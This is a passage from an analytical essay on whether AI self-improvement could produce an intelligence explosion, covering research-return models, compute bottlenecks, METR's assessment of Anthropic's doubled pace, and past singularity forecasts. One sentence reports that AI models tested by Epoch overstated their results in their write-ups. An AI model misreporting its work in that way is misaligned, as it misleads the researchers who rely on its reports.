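Ord thinks generation times almost certainly have a minimum. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, and improving pretraining takes months. An AI agent can rewrite the software around its own model in seconds, but this changes only a small part of the system, and the gains soon run out. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improvement, adds that a larger gain in one generation need not shorten the next, and that checking each new system may take more resources.

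Ord finds it plausible that growth would speed up while machines replace people in the loop, settle into a very fast exponential once each round of the loop can't get any shorter, and level off as capability approaches some limit. Over a long enough period, this path would look like Modis's S-curve, though its ceiling could be many thousands of times higher than the present level. Ord also warns that a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year, even if the shape of the curve didn't change.

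### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that it would go on to surpass it by orders of magnitude. He gives five reasons. One is that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and the other four are about why growth slows.

Thorstad first argues that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty new drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip makers' research fell eighteen-fold, and they kept Moore's law going only by spending far more on research. He adds that the difficulty comes from the problems, not the people working on them, so it would affect artificial researchers too.

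This is good evidence that β is above zero, but advocates' models already include that, as Thorstad acknowledges. An explosion requires λ to be larger than β, and falling research productivity doesn't rule that out. Chip makers had to get extra researchers and money from outside the laboratory, whereas in the AI loop each improvement supplies more researchers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* reports a similar reply from the economic modellers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who argue that growth can still feed on itself if the returns to research diminish slowly enough.

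With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, growth explodes even though each improvement needs more research than the last. El Louadi misses this when he says that an intelligence explosion should make each improvement cheaper. His evidence is that annual research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion between 2020 and 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so the gains had to shrink as models approached the top.

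Thorstad next objects that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If AI makes nine-tenths of the work instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole job goes only ten times faster. The arithmetic is right, and it is a serious problem for anyone who expects an explosion while people still have to do part of the research. But this limit on speed rises as AI takes over more of the work. If only a hundredth is left, the job can go a hundred times faster.

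Thorstad also points to physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. These limits matter most for a takeoff that depends on new hardware. Better software can improve AI on existing chips, although this improvement must have a limit too. Neither Thorstad nor the advocates show how high that limit is.

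His last argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in performance.

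Chalmers's warning about rescaled measures applies to the chess example. Players' strength is usually given in Elo points, which Ord explains are essentially the logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of winning. A program that gains 100 points every year improves linearly in Elo, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Thorstad invited advocates to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially, and METR's task lengths, published after his paper, are a candidate. Yet Ord thinks they are probably the wrong tool for detecting a singularity, because the measured length could go to infinity if an AI system became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, even if it still couldn't do other things that people do.

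Thorstad also complains that advocates take fast growth at one moment as evidence that it will last. Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person, for example, comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. Ord's mathematics supports this complaint, but skeptics face the same problem. Unless we assume a particular form of equation, no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out a singularity, because what happens later can always make up for what happened earlier. A year of rising or falling returns is therefore some evidence for or against an explosion, but not proof.

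### Computing power and experiments

The step L = CA treats computing power only as something artificial researchers run on. They also need it for experiments, because nobody can be sure a new training method works without trying it. If the number of researchers grows a thousandfold and the number of chips stays the same, most of their ideas will have to wait to be tested.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to describe how well labour can replace computing power in research. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. If it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. Suppose the two inputs have equal weight and one unit of each produces one unit of research. With computing power fixed and σ at 2, ten thousand times as much labour produces about 2,550 times as much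 research. With σ at 0.5, ten times as much labour produces only 1.8 times as much, and no amount of labour can produce more than twice as much. When σ is below 1, the formula *r* = 1 + λ − β no longer holds, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as AI improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that decade, so they measured how far the companies had shifted from people to chips. Their estimate was 2.58, which would mean that labour can easily replace computing power. But the largest models also grew enormously, and so did the cost of testing an idea at full scale. When they replaced each company's raw computing power with the number of near-full-scale experiments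 it could afford, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

So data from the same companies and years support opposite conclusions, depending on how one defines the input. The data are also limited. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for the computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024.

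Advocates can answer that better researchers need fewer or smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-sized one, a company can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu hold this ratio fixed, and AI that kept improving it would ease the bottleneck. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help in the same way, because companies would also use them to train more powerful models, which would require larger experiments. The reply therefore depends on how well AI can predict the results of large experiments from small ones, which researchers can test.

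### Estimates of the returns

Most researchers estimate the ratio λ/β, which many also call *r*. It is the number of times AI efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. The threshold for an explosion is 1 for both this ratio and the exponent in the feedback equation, but they are different quantities. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, for example, the exponent is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.5.

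In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares his estimate with earlier ones. Erdil and colleagues used data on computer chess, Davidson and Houlden used computer vision, and Ho and Whitfill made separate estimates for vision and language models.

| Estimate | Field | Central ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
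| Tadepalli | Mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Four of the five ranges include 1, and this uncertainty greatly affects the projected growth. If we set λ at 0.5 and *k* at 1 per year and start from an efficiency of 1, the chess ratio gives an efficiency of about 57 after five years. Tadepalli's ratio gives about 235, compared with 148 for plain exponential growth. The language-model ratio gives no five-year figure because efficiency becomes infinite after four years and three months.

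Tadepalli gets 1.07 by dividing the growth rate of AI efficiency by that of staff at leading laboratories. He estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold per year and staff about 2.4-fold, and takes the ratio of the logarithms. Because the denominator counts only people, the true ratio is lower if some of the progress came from having more chips for experiments, since extra researchers would then have contributed less than he estimates.

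Tadepalli also rejects the idea that enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. The usual model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore divides research into tasks, and an explosion requires AI both to become more efficient at the tasks it can do and to keep taking over tasks that only people can do. If AI only becomes more efficient, progress still has to wait for the work that only people can do, and if it only gains new abilities, the same computing power is spread over more tasks.

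Tadepalli's central estimate for the second requirement is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. He drew values for all the uncertain quantities 200,000 times, and both requirements were met in 49 percent of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges he drew from are rough. His model also leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, so it doesn't address the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing everything else in the model. Published figures for that rate differ by a factor of ten.

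### What an advocate has to state

An advocate who bases a forecast of rapid takeoff on these equations must first say which quantity will grow. If an AI system's error rate falls from one task in ten to one in a thousand, the average number of tasks between mistakes rises from 10 to 1,000, but the success rate rises only from 90 percent to 99.9. If the system became perfect, the first measure would be infinite and the second would be 100 percent. Explosive growth in the first measure therefore wouldn't establish that machines will outthink us, and neither would growth in efficiency if the extra researchers were no cleverer than the old ones.

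She also has to state the form of the equation and defend it, because a power law and a loop with a minimum generation time can fit the same past data but give different forecasts. She has to do the same for the parameters, which are the starting pace, λ, β, how well labour can replace computing power, and the length of the shortest possible round. Finally, she has to say where the model stops applying. A skeptic who expects an S-curve likewise has to give a ceiling and some evidence for it, since the century would go very differently with a ceiling at twice the present level than with one at a million times that level.

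Suppose someone predicts that AI efficiency will follow dA/dt = A^1.2 until it is a thousand times today's level. It would get there in about 3.7 years, compared with 6.9 years for exponential growth and 14.9 years if the exponent were 0.8. Others could check the forecast before then. After two and a half years, efficiency should have risen 32-fold and its percentage growth rate should have doubled. If the exponent were 0.8, the growth rate would instead have halved by the time efficiency had risen that much.

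## What measurements of AI doing AI research show

Checking a forecast like that requires measuring the self-improvement loop while it runs. In this loop, AI does part of the work of AI research, the research speeds up, and models then improve faster. Each step can happen without the next. If AI writes all of a laboratory's code but every training run still takes three months, research may hardly speed up. If research goes twice as fast but each discovery improves models half as much, models improve at the same pace as before. Most published figures cover only AI's share of the work, which is the easiest step to measure but the least direct evidence of whether models are improving faster.

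### AI's share of the work

Claude wrote over 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae described in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). Earlier in the year, Anthropic had put the figure at 80 percent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company also disclosed that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

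Nothing else at Anthropic has grown 45-fold per engineer, so most of that code must be worth less than code used to be. Thomas Kwa worked out what an earlier, eightfold rise could imply. Suppose an engineer spends half her time writing code and half on other work, and every piece of code needs its share of the other work. If AI makes the coding instantaneous, she can spend all her time on the other work, but her output of code can only double. An eightfold rise therefore means either that AI has taken over much of the other work too, or that engineers now write code they wouldn't have bothered with before. One reader of Kwa's post described an example of the second case, in which a team tests more product ideas because testing is easy but finds good ones about as often as before.

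Economists have found a similar gap outside the AI companies. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, without a matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that the extra changes worked, but weaker evidence that they were useful, because developers can meet such a target by splitting one change into two, and a change that works can still be unimportant.

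Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers more than code. It estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. An estimate like this requires a list of research tasks and a judgment about each one. The research group Epoch AI drew up such a list and rated over sixty tasks, in six categories, from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates them. Anthropic based its figure on ratings from its own models, which were in effect assessing their own work.

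The rise in six months is striking even if the ratings are rough, but 26 percent is less impressive than it sounds. If it measures working time, and Claude does its part instantly while people do the rest at the old pace, research goes only 1.35 times as fast. How much the figure matters also depends on which tasks make up the other 74 percent, and choosing what to investigate is likely to be among the last to be automated.

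### Whether research goes faster

For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic asked researchers whether AI was speeding up their work. METR (2026), which also produced the task-length measurements, considered the results weak evidence. It criticized the sample size, the coarse questions and their framing, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but relied on other evidence to reach that conclusion. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they used AI tools, yet believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20 percent faster.

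In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Google's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

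In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind appeared to contradict this. He called recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Both statements can be true. AI's help could be a major factor even if progress continues at its usual rate, if progress would otherwise have slowed. AI may also have started to make a difference only during the autumn. The October statement is still the better evidence, because it refers to an index the company had tracked over time and gives another explanation for the one result above the trend.

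A company doesn't always gain by exaggerating how much its AI speeds up research. Google has set capability levels for automating and accelerating AI research, which call for extra caution once a model reaches them. FutureSearch notes that the model card for Argon lists both levels as "not reached". A company that reported a large speed-up would find it harder to claim that its model hadn't reached such levels.

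### Research on unseen problems

None of these figures can show whether AI could take over the parts of research that people still do. To test that, someone has to give an AI system a research problem whose answer people know and the system doesn't.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to come up with something as good as a training method that human researchers had recently invented. The models had never seen the method, and Epoch let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The models overstated their results in their write-ups, which is a reason for caution about Anthropic's use of its own models as judges. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are little evidence of whether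 they could have invented it.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the machine learning conference NeurIPS. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power for each question. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors, who judged the results, rejected both.

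*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains why such elaborate tests are worth the effort. Most evaluations of AI research use narrow tasks on which a program can verify success. Agents have made a lot of progress on those tasks, prompting speculation that self-improvement is close, but much of real research can't be checked this way. Two papers are a very small sample, though, and someone who has spent a year on a question may judge a different answer too harshly. Laboratories had also released stronger models by the end of the year.

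Anthropic's own experiment produced results more favorable to AI. The company took difficult decision points from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of the next step with the human researcher's. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. The rise is notable because the experiment tests judgment more than coding. But a person had already framed the problem and brought the session to that point, whereas the agents in the NeurIPS study had to carry out a whole project by themselves. An AI system can be good at single steps and still fail at a project that takes a hundred of them. A laboratory could use such systems to speed up its research, but it could not hand the research over to them.

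### A doubled pace at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct measurement of how fast AI improves when AI helps do the research. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

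Models of different generations are hard to compare because a test that is hard for an old model may be trivial for a new one. The Epoch Capabilities Index solves this by merging many benchmarks into one scale, and Anthropic has its own version. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores have risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose before. The estimates below come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

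| Analysis | Recent pace compared with earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| Main estimate, 95 percent interval | 1.5–2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. The index has no natural unit, so a doubled slope on it could be a smaller change on another scale. The tasks also have clear answers, so the result may not extend to messier work. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's summary that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

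People outside the company would have had trouble seeing this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone are also consistent with Anthropic making one jump with its Mythos model and then returning to its old pace. The unreleased models rule that out. On Epoch's public index, the best score from any developer had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, against a previous high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra, as Epoch reported in *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*. Five points is a little over four months of progress at the earlier rate. Epoch judged the score to be above the earlier trend, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later, so the public data also provide some evidence of acceleration, though two models aren't enough to establish a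 new trend.

The assessment's main weakness is that nobody else can check it. Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR also never asked to try the unreleased models. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

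Brinsa recounts that in August Anthropic announced that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The more modest public wording counts against the suspicion that the company inflates its figures to impress investors.

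### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A doubled pace supports the case for a feedback loop only if AI caused the doubling. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and thought other factors had probably influenced its start in late 2025. It was confident that the cause was not faster growth in the computing power used to train models.

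In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that the effect on researchers must be much larger than a factor of two. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If each used to supply half of it, and total progress doubles while training compute grows at the old rate, the contribution of better methods has to triple, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the old total rate of progress. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the speed-up in methods at two to three times.

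Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, the speed-up in methods is the square root of the speed-up in labour. Labour must therefore go four to nine times as fast for methods to improve two to three times as fast. Good ideas also run out sooner at the higher pace, so Cotra estimates that labour must go roughly ten times as fast. Anthropic staff informally report a labour speed-up of about twelve times. The agreement is encouraging but not very strong evidence, since METR had good reasons to distrust such self-reports.

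Other estimates of the labour speed-up needed to double progress vary widely. Anthropic once estimated that doubling would take roughly ten times the gain it was then observing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, suggesting that a 40-fold speed-up would do far more than double progress and guessing that a fivefold one would be enough. The timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about eightfold. With conversion rates this uncertain, nobody can reliably infer how much AI helps researchers from benchmark scores, or infer capability from researchers' productivity.

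A more basic objection comes from Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. METR ruled out training compute, but a laboratory also uses computing power for experiments, and it has a strong reason to buy more once AI gives its researchers more ideas to test. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

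In this model, tripling the pace of progress with the same research compute takes 7.4 times as much labour. If the laboratory also quadruples its research compute, it needs only 2.4 times as much labour. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half after accounting for the extra compute.

How much of the speed-up came from extra compute affects what happens next, even if AI deserves credit for that compute because the company would not have bought it otherwise. A laboratory can run more copies of an AI researcher on the chips it has, but more experiments require more chips, which take money and factories. If chips supplied much of the speed-up, further acceleration depends on buying them at an ever faster rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no bottlenecks that would obviously prevent more acceleration over the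 next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis.

### What mathematics can tell us about AI research

AI made its most spectacular advances of 2026 in mathematics. According to Klainerman, OpenAI used as many as 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing power on the Navier–Stokes problem. On 6 October it released hundreds of AI-generated manuscripts at once, including work on the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

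These successes refute the idea that AI can only repeat what is in its training data. They also give some reason to expect success in AI research, since both fields require long chains of reasoning and a sense of which approach is worth pursuing. Some of the mathematics bears directly on AI, because neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices. OpenAI has released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). The schoolbook way of multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*³ steps. For matrices with 10,000 rows, *n*^2.25 is a thousand times smaller than *n*³, but the exponent leaves out a constant factor. In earlier methods of this kind, the constant was so large that ordinary methods remained faster at any practical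 size, so the proof may not reduce the computing that AI needs.

The main reason for doubt is that AI research depends on slow and expensive experiments for feedback. A proof checker, by contrast, can test each step of a proof in moments and at almost no cost, so thousands of agents can try different approaches and discard the failures. Mathematicians had also already stated the famous problems exactly, while much of AI research consists of deciding which question to ask.

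Klainerman adds that discoveries such as calculus and quantum mechanics depended on new concepts, and he asks what measure of success a machine could have optimized to find them. He expects that, for the foreseeable future, only humans will make the improvements in AI that need new ideas. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, disagrees, at least about mathematics, and predicts that AI will propose good conjectures and definitions within a few years. Even if Klainerman is right, a takeoff might not need new concepts. Laboratories have improved AI a great deal by making many modest changes to existing methods, and a machine that found such changes ten times as fast would matter even if it never came up with a new concept.

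Epoch's test of an unseen training method is more direct evidence of how well AI can do AI research than any theorem. Some of the models tested were available during the same autumn. The best score without prior knowledge of the answer was 15 percent.

### Whether any system has improved itself

El Louadi wrote at the end of November 2025 that no AI architecture had ever shown "sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement". He said every experiment designed to test for it had produced modest gains that levelled off after one or two cycles. He added that human researchers had conceived every major architectural advance since 2023. He also argued that progress followed a smooth curve set by the computing power people chose to buy, with no bend to suggest that AI was accelerating it.

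Later evidence undermines El Louadi's argument from the missing bend. METR found a bend at Anthropic that began in the weeks before he finished his paper, and it was confident that training compute didn't explain it. He couldn't have known this, because the clearest evidence came from models that Anthropic hadn't released. But his argument assumed that outsiders would have seen any acceleration by then, and they hadn't seen this one.

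His claim about autonomy still holds. According to METR, AI cannot yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers see "signs of life". Some smaller systems improve themselves. Klainerman describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, which repeatedly rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes on programming problems, so it can get better at making further changes. But people designed the tests, and the system does not rewrite its underlying language model.

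Whether the improvement is "sustained" is harder to judge. In a sustained loop, better models should speed up work on the next models, which should in turn speed up work on the ones after that. An average pace over one year can't show this. Anthropic's pace would average twice the old rate if it jumped to that level and stayed there all year, or if it climbed steadily from 1.5 to 2.5 times the old rate. The jump would be a one-off benefit from a good new tool, while the climb would look much more like the start of an intelligence explosion. At the end of 2026, AI is helping people to improve AI, probably by enough to show up in the results of at least one company. Nobody has shown a system that keeps improving itself without people, or a loop that has repeated several times at increasing speed.

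### What would count as good evidence

*When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that existing evidence is not sufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. It warns that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, and that most of what the public knows comes from patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

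A good measurement program would put outcomes ahead of activity. Code per engineer rose 45-fold while the pace of capability gains roughly doubled, so a forecaster who relied on the amount of code would have greatly overestimated progress. The program would also test models on problems whose solutions they haven't been exposed to. These tests quickly stop being valid, as Epoch found when newer models had already been exposed to the answer, so new problems are needed regularly. Researchers who let AI attempt their unpublished questions are a good source.

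Outsiders should take these measurements and be able to publish enough for others to check their work. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organizations and give them access to data comparable to that of its internal risk teams. This would be a real improvement if the organizations can compare their conclusions, though it would help less if the company redacts the evidence each time.

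Rival laboratories could also adopt a common measure. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text before any further training. He suggested that laboratories use it to set common limits. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's record, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, since it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A model could therefore become a much better researcher with no change in its loss.

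Thresholds should be fixed in advance, or each side will interpret the result as what it expected. Anthropic deserves credit for setting one. Cotra summarizes its scaling policy of July 2026 as saying that AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress once capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided the increase is plausibly due to AI automating research. But METR's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the threshold of 2. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed it, while the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed an early warning threshold. A useful threshold also has to specify how certain the measurement must be and who decides whether it has been met.

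An outside group could fix its method in January 2027 and repeat the measurement a year later. Two findings together would be strong evidence for a rapid takeoff. The first is that several laboratories were improving their models four times as fast as before October 2025, while computing power for training and experiments had grown no faster than it did then. The second is that AI agents had matched unpublished human methods in most of a dozen tests like Epoch's. The pace of improvement would have doubled for a second time, and neither extra chips nor a single good tool would explain it.

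If AI's share of Anthropic's research rose from 26 percent to 80 percent while the company's models improved no faster than in 2026, that would be strong evidence against a singularity. It would mean that research problems were getting harder at least as fast as AI added research effort, as the feedback equation predicts when *r* is 1 or less.

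## How singularity forecasts have fared and how to score them

People have been predicting dates for something like a singularity for more than a century, and many of those dates have passed. Skeptics have made forecasts too, though fewer of them named a year.

### The advocates' dates

Henry Adams made one of the earliest singularity forecasts in a 1909 essay, later published in his book *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He divided the history of human thought into phases and assumed that each phase's length in years was the square root of the previous one's. A religious phase of 90,000 years led to a mechanical phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. An electric phase would then last √300 years, or about seventeen and a half, and an "ethereal" phase about four. This would "bring Thought to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921". If the mechanical phase lasted another century,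 the limit would come around 2025. Fisher and Severini mention only the 2025 date, which makes Adams look more farsighted than he was.

His rule also gives different results in different units. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so in months the electric phase would last only five years. Adams did not commit himself on what would happen at the limit. He thought that thought might settle into an indefinitely long stationary period, or that people might gain control of "cosmic forces on a cosmic scale", and almost any century would fit one of these descriptions.

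Later advocates made clearer predictions, so we can tell that they were wrong. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.* lists other failed predictions by leading AI researchers. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, said in 1970 that human-level AI was three to eight years away.

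Vinge knew about this record, and his 1993 paper mentions the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. To avoid a moving deadline, he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. His abstract also gives a looser deadline, "within thirty years", which passed in 2023. In *The Technological Singularity* (2010), the notes for a conference talk, he kept the original window. That window has four years left, so his forecast hasn't failed yet.

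The most exact date came from the 1960 population curve of Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues, which reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has now passed, with a little over eight billion people alive. Slate Star Codex's *1960* points out that an economist in ancient Egypt, medieval Burgundy or Victorian England could likewise have extended the long-run trend in economic growth and found that it went to infinity early in the twenty-first century. Growth rates had risen for thousands of years but stopped rising around 1960, so a trend's age is a poor guarantee that it will continue.

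### Kurzweil's two report cards

Kurzweil made enough dated predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for other people to grade them as a batch. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and had nine volunteers rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. Of their ratings, 42 percent were true or weakly true, and 46 percent were false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through a website for volunteers, was harsher, at 30 percent and 57 percent. Kurzweil had scored his own predictions at 102 out of 108 on one count and 127 out of 147 on another.

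His predictions for 2019 did worse. When 34 volunteers rated 105 statements, about half of their ratings were "false" and about a quarter were on the true side. They were unanimous on five statements, all rated false and all about virtual reality, such as telephone calls with three-dimensional images and a convincing artificial sense of touch. The statement they rated most accurate was that a human underclass would still exist.

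These percentages are rough, because the predictions differ widely in difficulty. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first prediction false and the second true, although the second was much easier to make. Many of the predictions are also correlated, since faster computers would make a dozen of them true at once. Chance can also decide whether a prediction comes true by its deadline. Kurzweil expected most meetings to be remote by 2019, which was false that year but true the next because of a pandemic.

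Armstrong called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". That seems fair, since most of the predictions were specific enough that guessing would have gotten much less than 30 percent right. But few of them were about superintelligence, and Kurzweil's dates for human-level AI (2029) and the singularity (2045) have not yet arrived. The report cards give a reason to expect his dates to be too early and to trust his twenty-year forecasts less than his ten-year ones, and he published the 2045 date forty years ahead.

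### The skeptics' dates

Modis's 72 percent ceiling for internet use applied only to the United States. He expected a ceiling not much above 67 percent in the European Union, and growth from 18 percent to 33 percent in ten years in the rest of the world. He first published these figures in 2005 and repeated them in 2012. The American forecast looked accurate for about a decade. According to FRED's *Internet users for the United States*, a table of World Bank data, the share stayed between roughly 70 and 75 percent from 2007 to 2015. It then jumped to 86 percent in a single year and reached 95 percent in 2024. A change in how users were counted may explain part of the jump, but the share has since remained far above his ceiling.

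Internet use has reached 74 percent of the population worldwide and 94 percent in high-income countries, according to ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025). Modis can answer that he expected only a slow decade, after which a new S-curve might begin. This saves the forecast by making the ceiling temporary. It also makes his account of the internet resemble Kurzweil's account of computing, in which one curve flattens and another takes over.

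Modis has also made successful forecasts. When many people feared that AIDS would spread without limit, he fitted a curve to American data up to 1988 and concluded that the disease would level off at about 2.3 percent of all deaths. The figures for the next decade agreed with his forecast.

In *In the Year 9595*, Shermer (2012), the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, joked about singularity forecasts that "we are 10 years away … and always will be". The joke gives no date, so it can't be proven wrong. But in the same column he wrote that AI was "centuries away" from matching human intelligence. That forecast can be tested, and after fourteen years it looks doubtful. Chen and colleagues argue that AI has already reached the human level, and even their critics would find it hard to defend a wait of centuries.

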